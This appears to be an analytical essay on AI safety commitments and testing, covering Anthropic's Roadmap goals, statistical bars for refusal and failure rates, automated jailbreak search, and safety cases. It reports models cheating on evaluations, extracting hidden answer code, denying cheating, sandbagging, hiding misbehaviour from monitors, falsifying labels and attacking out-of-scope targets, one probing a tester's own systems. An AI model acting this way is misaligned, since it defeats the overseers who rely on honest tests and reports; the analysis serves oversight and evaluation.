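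The recommendations become firmer in two situations, both involving models that could automate much of AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can already make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay development until it can. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this leaves out the case he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor is close behind with weaker safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead with development.

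Anthropic's policy states no consequence for failing to maintain even the protections it promises unconditionally. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, who reviewed the rewritten policy soon after it appeared, note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain them.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so this was not automatically a breach. Still, few people who read that Anthropic would "maintain or improve" its filters would have expected such a large exception.

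### Grading the Roadmap

The table below lists every goal Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026. The original wording and dates come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive the company keeps next to the Roadmap.

| Goal | Original date | Outcome | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April | It started two projects |
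| Work out what isolated, extremely secure networks would need and cost | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then declared "broadly achieved" | It moved resources to general security improvements |
| Build a prototype that checks whether outputs come from the right model | 30 September 2026 | Declared achieved | The prototype runs on live traffic |
| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none | 1 April 2026 for the report | Report finished 29 March; follow-on goal declined on 5 May | Other internal processes would push the work along |
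| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework, dated June, fulfils the goal |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October | It is rethinking which alignment goals work best |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 | An automated system beat the human entries |

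Three of the February goals are still open. Anthropic wants fully automated investigations of attacks and much closer monitoring of its own AI development by January 2027, and a broad improvement in security by July 2027.

By its own account, Anthropic met five of the seven closed goals on or about the original date, met one four and a half months late, and fell short on one. This record is respectable, but it is less impressive given that three of the five goals met on time consisted of choosing projects, writing a report and publishing proposals. Anthropic had said in advance that it was "highly confident" of meeting two of these.

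The data-retention entry is easy to misread as a failure. Anthropic lets many customers use its models without any record of their conversations, which protects privacy but makes misuse harder to spot. It promised a report on the problem and, within six weeks, either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. It delivered the report three days early and made the announcement on time. So it kept its word, but the promise was such that doing nothing further in public also counted as keeping it. (Anthropic says that it has a major project under way to improve data retention for certain future models.)

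The isolated-network project is harder to judge. Anthropic postponed it ten days before the deadline, saying that the same resources would improve safety more if spent on general security. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it would need, which goes beyond the paper exercise it had first promised. But it had mostly set physical security aside, and its public log includes no figures for cost or time. "Broadly achieved" seems a fair description, but no outsider could confirm it.

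Anthropic fell short most clearly on its alignment goal. It kept the constitution public, reported on how well its models follow it, and used interpretability (methods for examining what happens inside a model) in its recent assessments. It also promised to challenge its own alignment arguments thoroughly, for instance by testing whether its methods detect models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic had been highly confident about this work and only moderately confident about the interpretability work.

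Anthropic also stopped routinely running a check of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. This may be good management, but a check can find nothing either because the data are clean or because the check is weak. The company could tell which by planting some bad data and seeing whether the check finds it.

The goal had already changed once. It first required Anthropic to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July, Anthropic changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. If Anthropic revised the constitution internally on 1 February and deployed a model trained on the revision on 1 June, the old deadline for updating the public version would be 2 May, and the new one 30 August.

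### Eight questions and three generations of filter

Only the jailbreak goal produced a numerical result. Anthropic's bug bounty pays outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past its filters, and it has had hundreds of participants. The goal was to build an in-house method that does at least as well as all of them combined. Anthropic called this a research problem and was only moderately confident of success.

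Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison used eight questions from the bounties and three successive generations of the biological weapons filters, which makes 24 pairs of question and filter. The system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and tied it in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

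The system is unlikely to have come out ahead in all 24 pairs by luck. The pairs are not independent, because the same eight questions recur and each generation of filter may share weaknesses with the one before. But even if we count each question only once, the system came out ahead on all eight, which would happen about once in 256 tries if it were evenly matched with the best human on each.

However, the test is narrower than the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the test covers only the biological filters. The goal also concerned what the participants could find collectively. Beating the best single entry on each question is demanding, but hundreds of participants might still find a wider variety of tricks. Anthropic judged its own findings "more substantial in aggregate", which is the standard it had set, and has promised a longer account. That account should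 explain how it scored the entries and whether the system had learned from the human ones.

The system attacks the filters, and it got further against them than any bounty hunter did, so the result is also not evidence that the filters are good. Anthropic benefits if it uses the findings to repair the filters, but the goal did not require any repairs. If outsiders build a similar system, filters that held up against the bounty hunters of 2025 may no longer be enough.

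### The argument for softer goals

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping the old promise: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were moving slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, calls its highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

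Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, goes further and argues that softer goals can achieve more. Suppose a company has promised to pause unless it can stop a hostile state from stealing its model. Its engineers think this would take five years, but they expect dangerous abilities in two. They can try approaches that are unlikely to work or carry on as before, but neither makes the goal realistic. Meanwhile, the people who test the model know that a bad result would force the company to pause, so they are under pressure to find that the model is not dangerous yet. If the company instead sets a goal that is hard but possible within a year, every department can plan around it, and nobody has to distort test results to keep the launch on schedule.

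Karnofsky's best example is the set of filters against chemical and biological weapons. Besides the research, engineers had to build the filters into live products, partners who sell access to Claude had to run them, and someone had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. He thinks a publicly declared goal, backed by the company's leaders, kept this work coordinated. He expects the same pressure to work without the threat of a pause, since missing a goal still embarrasses the company and can count against people in performance reviews, but he says this is an open question.

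The example is weaker support for soft goals than it seems, because Anthropic built those filters under the old policy, when it treated such safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It shows that an achievable goal can work when a launch depends on it, but not that the filters would have arrived as quickly without that requirement.

The Alabama trial in the last section offers some support for such goals. Doctors who saw an achievable benchmark gave more flu vaccines, though nobody punished those who missed it. But that benchmark was calculated from their colleagues' results, while Anthropic chooses its own targets.

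Karnofsky's point about honest testing has held up better. A company that faces no automatic penalty for an unwelcome finding has less reason to hide it, and the August report on Anthropic's risks included several such findings, among them the first disclosure of the 133 million unfiltered exchanges. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned behaviour by its models might cause a catastrophe, from "very low" in February to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that he had been sceptical of these reports and "was wrong", since Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it did not have to.

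### A goal that can be moved

Mowshowitz has not changed his mind about the policy as a whole. In his review of the February version, he called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thought the old safety levels were meant to force Anthropic either to keep its promises or to admit that it had not. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He says a company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument to convince itself.

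He concedes that rules sometimes have to be relaxed, because nobody would dare to set strict rules that could never be loosened. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a decision that depends on it is already pending, and he wants companies to make some real sacrifice even when they have come to think the rule is silly.

Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of the promise to pause. A company that released a model after promising not to would face a scandal and perhaps action from a regulator. Releasing a model after publishing a long report that concludes the risk is too high would probably attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the Roadmap or the risk reports.

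Williams and Freund nevertheless came to favour the rewrite on balance. The old promise included the escape clause about competitors mentioned in the first section, and they already doubted that the company would ever pause. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind its rivals, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow.

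That reasoning justifies softening the promises Anthropic could not keep, but it doesn't explain why the company had to soften the ones it could. The filters were already running, and Anthropic describes their cost as reasonable, so it could have promised to withdraw a model from public use if they fell below a stated level. Williams and Freund suggest similar commitments that wouldn't require Anthropic to predict the future, such as minimum staffing or funding for each Roadmap goal, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain ability.

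Anthropic's policy has some protection against easy revision. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a separate trust, and Anthropic publishes a record of each one. Even so, Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July. Some revisions tightened it, for example by letting the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports. Another loosened it by requiring Anthropic to share the full reports with at least 200 employees, when previously all staff with regular clearance could read them.

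The Roadmap has less protection. Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company can't carry it out. The May postponement doesn't obviously break this commitment, since Anthropic said it had found a better use for the resources. But almost any company that misses a goal could say the same, because it will have used the time for something else.

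### What happens to targets under pressure

Public services have used targets for much longer, and their experience suggests that tougher consequences for missing them create problems of their own. In the early 2000s the English health service published hospitals' results against national targets, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) found that reported performance improved a great deal, but that the incentive to cheat also grew.

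Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report that about a third of the services "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. At one hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

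Later research found that targets can do more good than harm even when people game them. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, examined the rule that emergency departments should deal with patients within four hours. The rule distorted some decisions, because doctors admitted more people to hospital as the deadline approached, but waits became shorter and fewer patients died.

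Hard commitments and soft goals probably invite AI companies to game them in different ways. Under a hard commitment, a company is tempted to misreport the result or to decide that a model has not quite crossed the threshold. Under a soft goal, it has little reason to lie about missing the goal, but more reason to choose goals it is sure to meet, describe a partial result generously, or retire a goal soon after the date has passed. None of this requires bad faith, since a manager who must report publicly on five projects will naturally prefer ones that will be finished.

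Anthropic publishes its confidence in each goal, which helps guard against the first of these. If a company is highly confident of everything on its list, readers can tell that the list is not ambitious. The eye hospital illustrates another risk. Anthropic's jailbreak test covers biological filters because it ran the bounties there, and its staff could easily improve those filters while a less measured route, such as the contractors' unfiltered access, goes unwatched.

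The larger weakness is that Anthropic writes the goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to publish about the result. The policy provides for a yearly outside review, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not how well the work turned out. The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic reported on the jailbreak goal without examining any jailbreaks.

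METR's review of another Anthropic document, the February risk report, suggests how much an outside reader can add. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR examined the part on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such surveys. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report along the lines the two had discussed.

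Nobody has published a similar review of the Roadmap. The jailbreak result would be the easiest place to start. An outside tester could write eight new questions after Anthropic has finished building its system, give them to the system and to a fresh group of bounty hunters, and score both sets of answers without knowing which set came from the system.

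## Showing that a system meets the bar

The invented bar in the first section requires a model to refuse at least 98% of dangerous requests. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses exactly 980. The model may still miss the bar, because those requests are only a sample of what people might ask. A model that would refuse 97.5% of all dangerous requests misses the bar but would still refuse at least 980 out of 1,000 about 18% of the time.

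To guard against this, the tester must set the passing score above the bar. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 98% would answer 12 or fewer of the 1,000 requests less than 5% of the time. If the tester passes only models that answer at most 12, a measured refusal rate of at least 98.8%, then a model below the bar has less than a 5% chance of passing. This is what people mean by showing something "with 95% confidence".

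### Three thousand trials without a failure

Stricter bars need much bigger tests. Say the bar is a failure rate below 0.1%, or fewer than one dangerous answer per 1,000 requests. If a model's true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, its chance of getting through n requests without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so a tester needs about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure. (A handy rule is to divide three by the permitted rate.)

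Many models that meet the bar would fail this test. A model with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, gets through 3,000 requests without a failure only about 22% of the time. A company that wants a 90% chance of passing needs a model with a true failure rate near 0.0035%, about one twenty-eighth of the limit.

This is a way to derive a target from a minimum bar, without looking at peers or at what a company hopes to achieve. The target is the level at which a provider can expect to pass. It depends on the size of the test, because a longer test can allow a few failures and still give 95% confidence:

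| Failures allowed | Requests needed | True failure rate that gives a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 0.0035% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 0.011% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 0.030% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 0.041% |

A company can therefore run more tests or build a safer model. With 17,000 requests, the target is about two fifths of the permitted rate. To have a 90% chance of passing the 1,000-request test for the 98% bar, a model needs a true refusal rate of about 99.1%. A model that meets the first section's 99.5% target would pass almost every time.

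The arithmetic assumes that the requests are independent, but they may not be. If a tester writes 30 requests and has software reword each one 100 times, the model may treat all the versions of a request alike. The 3,000 trials would then provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

Marking errors can already keep a model from getting AILuminate's top grade, and they matter even more here. If an automatic marker wrongly flags only 0.1% of safe answers, a perfect model will fail the test 95% of the time. People can check the few flagged answers by hand, but it is harder to find the dangerous answers that the marker missed among the thousands it passed.

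The company also can't be allowed to repeat the test until the model passes. A model exactly at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Some published tests are already big enough for this kind of calculation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra, the model it released in September. An automated monitor flagged 34 responses (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is about 0.084%, so Astra would meet a hypothetical bar of 0.1%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with 73 flags (0.135%), would not. But OpenAI cautions that the results are a better guide to risks inside the company than to safety among its customers.

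### One success in ten

Long tests of dangerous ability involve far fewer runs. Testers have typically run the simulated 32-step attack only ten times per model. The cyber trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose is met after a single completion, even though its wording refers to the lower end of an exact confidence interval.

The lower end of the interval is the completion rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen only 2.5% of the time. It is about 0.25% after one completion in ten attempts and about 0.00025% after one in 10,000. Both are above zero, so the interval adds no protection against a chance result.

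Anterola and colleagues show how imprecise an estimate from ten attempts is. Two completions in ten give an interval for the completion rate from about 3% to 56%. Six in ten, the count they use for Claude Mythos Preview, give an interval from about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap too much to tell from the counts alone which model is better at the task. A tester would need about 250 attempts to estimate a 20% completion rate to within five percentage points.

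To protect against luck, the rule would need a level above zero. If the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 5%, for example, a model would have to complete the attack at least three times in ten. A model with a true rate of 20% would fall short of that about two times in three, so the test would often miss dangerous models it is meant to catch. A false alarm would only lead a company to add some extra safeguards. And a model that finishes once in 100 attempts is still useful to a criminal who can run it 100 times. It seems better to let a single completion trigger the rule and drop the confidence interval.

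The upper end of the interval deserves more attention than it gets, because under a rule that uses only the lower end, a model counts as harmless until somebody proves otherwise. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true completion rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate was below 5%, a company would need 59 failures in a row.

### Attackers don't pick requests at random

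These figures describe requests drawn at random from some population, but an attacker searches for the requests that work. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a model's refusals. A random test of 3,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, and the model would pass the 0.1% bar. But if one person finds the wording and posts it online, anyone can copy it and get past the refusals every time.

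One partial remedy is to score a model over many attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker reads the model's answers and adjusts its approach, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Scoring this way can change the result greatly. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI defences, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

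Test results also depend on the choice of attacker. A company can train a model against a particular set of attacks until it resists nearly all of them, but the model's score will then be a poor predictor of how well it resists new ones. OpenAI therefore has an attacker that played no part in training write half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. This is a sensible precaution, though OpenAI still builds both attackers.

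Another approach is to measure how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests. They needed about ten minutes to defeat the earlier system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later system's. In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours against GPT-5.5, but that test concerned cyber misuse, and AISI finds biological safeguards unusually strong, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

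AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A bar of "no universal jailbreak exists" would have failed all of them, and no tester could confirm that a system met it. A workable bar has to specify the attackers, their time and their access. For instance, it could require that five outside teams with 40 hours each fail to find a universal jailbreak. That would be a demanding standard by recent results, but five failed attempts are a small sample, compatible with 45% of similar teams succeeding.

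The hours needed to find a jailbreak also have to be related to harm. A seven-hour search would put off a casual user and might create enough suspicious traffic for the company to close the account, but a determined criminal group could spare the time. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. But a novice can copy a published jailbreak in almost no time, so the bar should also cover how quickly the company finds and fixes leaked jailbreaks.

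Expert hours may also become a less informative measure as software takes over the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and Anthropic's automated system has outperformed its human bounty hunters. Once software does the searching, a bar should also specify the software and the computing budget.

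### How hard the tester tried

A test of dangerous ability shows what a model did with the tester's tools and instructions, but criminals may find better ones. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, using a separate set of practice tasks, and then compared the result with its previous best setup for the same model. In late 2024, the best outside software raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, by almost 40% over a basic setup. AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

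Weak effort makes a model look safer in tests of both its abilities and its safeguards. Testers will underestimate the model's danger if they give it poor tools, and they will overestimate its safeguards if they attack them half-heartedly. A company that runs its own tests therefore has little reason to try harder unless the rules require it. The rules could set a minimum number of staff-days and a token budget for each test. For tests of ability, the tester also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal would otherwise count as an inability.

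### Models that recognise a test

Even a thorough tester may get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. One example is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. In 2025 AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when instructed to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no unprompted sandbagging, although in a few cases models recognised the test and acted differently.

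More recent models mention tests more often. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate assessment, Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found such reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

In one test, Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false labels would do. By the rule above, 20,000 runs without a failure put the rate below 0.015% with 95% confidence. But Apollo did not think low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given Astra's awareness of tests and the short time Apollo had.

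As a rough calculation, suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the runs, its failure rate in real use is twice the measured rate, which would turn Apollo's 0.17% into 0.34%. A company could tolerate a correction of that size, but if the model recognises 99% of the runs, the real rate is 100 times the measured one. The 50.6% figure covers only the awareness that Astra put into words, so nobody knows which correction applies.

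Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and AISI could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets it recognizes as simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

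Testers can try to make their tests more realistic and check whether they succeeded. OpenAI gave an AI judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor on only the tasks where neither had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is some evidence of a real improvement, if models usually mention a test when they recognise one.

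OpenAI's own results give reason to doubt this. The company found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models, and that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to. METR (2026) had anticipated the problem in its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that model's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Better alignment and better concealment would both reduce the amount of misbehaviour detected, so detecting little of it can't by itself show that a model has met a bar for trustworthy behaviour.

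### When a model cheats

METR's main purpose in June was to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depends enormously on how one counts those runs:

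| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A hypothetical trigger at 40 hours would fire in the second and third rows but not the first. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Each method has an obvious fault. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the interval for that method stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

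METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgment is reasonable, but METR's own test had not settled the question, and some of the evidence it used instead came from the company under review.

AISI reviewed records of its cyber tests for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, a setup error by AISI made the task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

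Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't help much. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI instead reads the records by hand before it publishes a result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. This is slow, and AISI worries that pressure to keep up with faster releases may leave too little time for it.

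When a score will be compared with a threshold, the testers should choose how to treat cheating before they see any results, and publish the score under the alternatives too. If that choice changes the decision, as it would for the 40-hour trigger, they need to close the loopholes and rerun the test before anyone counts the model as below the trigger.

### Leaving a margin

A result just inside the limit shouldn't count as a pass, because so much can go wrong. Measure 4.1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice calls for providers to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for uncertainty, including later gains in a model's abilities, tests that failed to bring out those abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. The chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, according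 to the European Commission.

The Code lets the provider choose the size of the margin, as it does the acceptance criteria, but the provider can at least show how it arrived at its figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside experts who repeated the provider's tests on past models found failure rates twice as high, and that rates rose by half between one test and the next as attackers improved. The margin is then a factor of three (2 × 1.5). For a bar of 0.1%, the provider must show a rate below about 0.033%, which takes roughly 9,000 requests without a failure instead of 3,000. Its target also becomes stricter, because a 90% chance of passing now requires a true rate near 0.0012%.

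For a capability threshold, the margin belongs below the worrying level. A company that would be worried by a 40-hour time horizon might set its trigger at 20 hours, so that it adds safeguards before a model reaches 40. With an interval as wide as METR's, even that margin might not be enough.

### Who runs the test

A company could make most of these choices in its own favor, which is the main reason for using outside testers. Their independence has limits, though. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat its review as robust formal oversight.

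Time and access can limit an outside tester just as much. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. METR says that no ordinary test before release can establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because this would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

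A rule requiring independent testing should therefore also guarantee the tester the version that the public will use, enough time, access to the model's reasoning and a right to publish the conclusion. A tester can report that a system did not meet the bar without revealing the technical details that companies have good reasons to keep secret.

### Putting the evidence into an argument

Somebody still has to explain why these results, taken together, show that the system is safe. Other industries call this explanation a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. Several AI companies now mention safety cases in their frameworks.

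For a cyber safety case, the top claim might be that a model can't carry out a serious attack without help, and the evidence might be that it failed all ten attempts at the 32-step test. An argument has to connect the two. It would need to cover why ten attempts were enough, whether the model had good tools and a realistic token budget, and how the testers knew it wasn't deliberately underperforming. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published AI example for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without such an argument.

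Their larger criticism is that AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want AI developers to start a safety case before training and update it until they retire the system. It would record, for example, whether the developer changed the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. Otherwise, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made.

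The criticism is persuasive because tests of a finished model can mislead in many ways. Decisions during development can provide evidence that later tests can't. For instance, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI does not train its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. A tester who saw only the finished model would find it hard to confirm that no such training had taken place.

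AI developers, however, often can't explain why a change in training made a model behave better, or tell whether the effect will last in unfamiliar situations, whereas an aircraft engineer can explain why a thicker engine blade survives a bird strike. A careful history of development decisions is still useful, but the safety argument can't yet rely on it as much as it does for an engine, so it will have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

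Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method depends on fitting the argument to each system. This doesn't rule out a minimum bar. A regulator can fix the permitted failure rate at 0.1% and still let each company argue in its own way that its system stays below it. But the company shouldn't be able to change the 0.1% when the argument turns out to be difficult. The company should also state in advance what would defeat its argument, such as a jailbreak that an outside team finds within 40 hours, so that everyone knows when it has to withdraw its claim.

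## What should follow a missed bar

Suppose the invented chat model from the first section went on sale after refusing 99% of dangerous requests, and a retest three months later finds that it refuses only 95%. It is now below its 98% bar, so the provider has to fix it, restrict it or withhold it. The provider should restrict or withhold the model before starting on a fix, because otherwise the public has a model below the bar until the fix is ready.

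Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage with public access and $0.32 billion with access for vetted customers only. Over a two-week repair, that comes to $2.6 billion with public access and $12 million with restricted access. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the gap is wide enough to make a good case for restricting access first and repairing afterwards.

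### Matching the response to the failure

The possible responses run roughly from the least disruptive to the most:

| Response | When it fits | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards, with the model still available | The failure is narrow and a tested fix is ready within hours | Many people can already exploit the failure |
| Narrower access | The safeguards are too weak for the public, but vetted users pose little risk | The model takes harmful actions whoever is using it |
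| Paused release | The model misses the bar before launch, or the tests can't settle whether it does | Staff already use the model inside the company |
| Withdrawal | The model is on the market and the provider can't bring the risk below the bar by restricting it | People have downloaded the weights |
| Halted training | The danger arises during training or testing, for example because the model breaks out of its test environment | An earlier dangerous version is already on sale |

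A provider has to choose a response that acts where the harm would happen, and a more drastic response isn't always more effective. Halting all training, for example, wouldn't fix a jailbreak in a model the provider already sells, and withdrawing that model wouldn't stop a more capable one, still in training, from probing the provider's own network.

For jailbreaks, the choice of response also depends on how serious the jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

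A jailbreak would score low on all four points if it took an expert two days to set up and then found one old software flaw that free models can also find. Adding a safeguard would be a reasonable response. If another jailbreak worked on the first try for most kinds of cyberattack and was available on a public forum, it would be hard to defend leaving the model open to everyone while engineers write a new filter.

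Anthropic has promised less than this for the worst cases. It will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that criminals are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It doesn't commit to narrowing access or withdrawing the model. Anthropic has invited comments on the draft scale, and it should revise the scale so that the strongest response starts before criminals do that kind of damage.

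### The parts of a remediation plan

Once the provider has contained the failure, it needs a plan for getting back above the bar. The EU's Code of Practice outlines one for the companies that sign it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before deploying it, and add safeguards if they are not. The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the steps in Measure 4.2. A company whose model poses unacceptable risks must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary. The company must also add safeguards and then repeat the risk assessment before going ahead.

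Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a company to check at least once a year whether it has followed its own safety framework, and sooner if it has reason to think something has gone wrong. The company must record any lapses and the reasons for them. If further lapses are likely, it must also draw up a remediation plan, whose contents the Code leaves largely to the company.

US clinical laboratories work under more exact rules, known as CLIA. Three times a year, an outside programme sends each laboratory samples to analyse, usually five for each substance it tests for, and for most substances the laboratory must get at least four right. If it fails one round, it must correct the problem and document the correction. If it fails two rounds out of three, federal regulators can bar it from that kind of test for at least six months, and it must pass two rounds in a row before they will consider lifting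 the ban. It can continue running the tests it does well during the ban.

Requiring two passes matters because each round has so few samples. A laboratory that gets each sample right 60% of the time has a 34% chance of passing one round but only an 11% chance of passing two. One that gets 95% right passes both about 96% of the time. The rules also forbid laboratories from sending the samples to another laboratory for analysis, which would be an easy way to pass.

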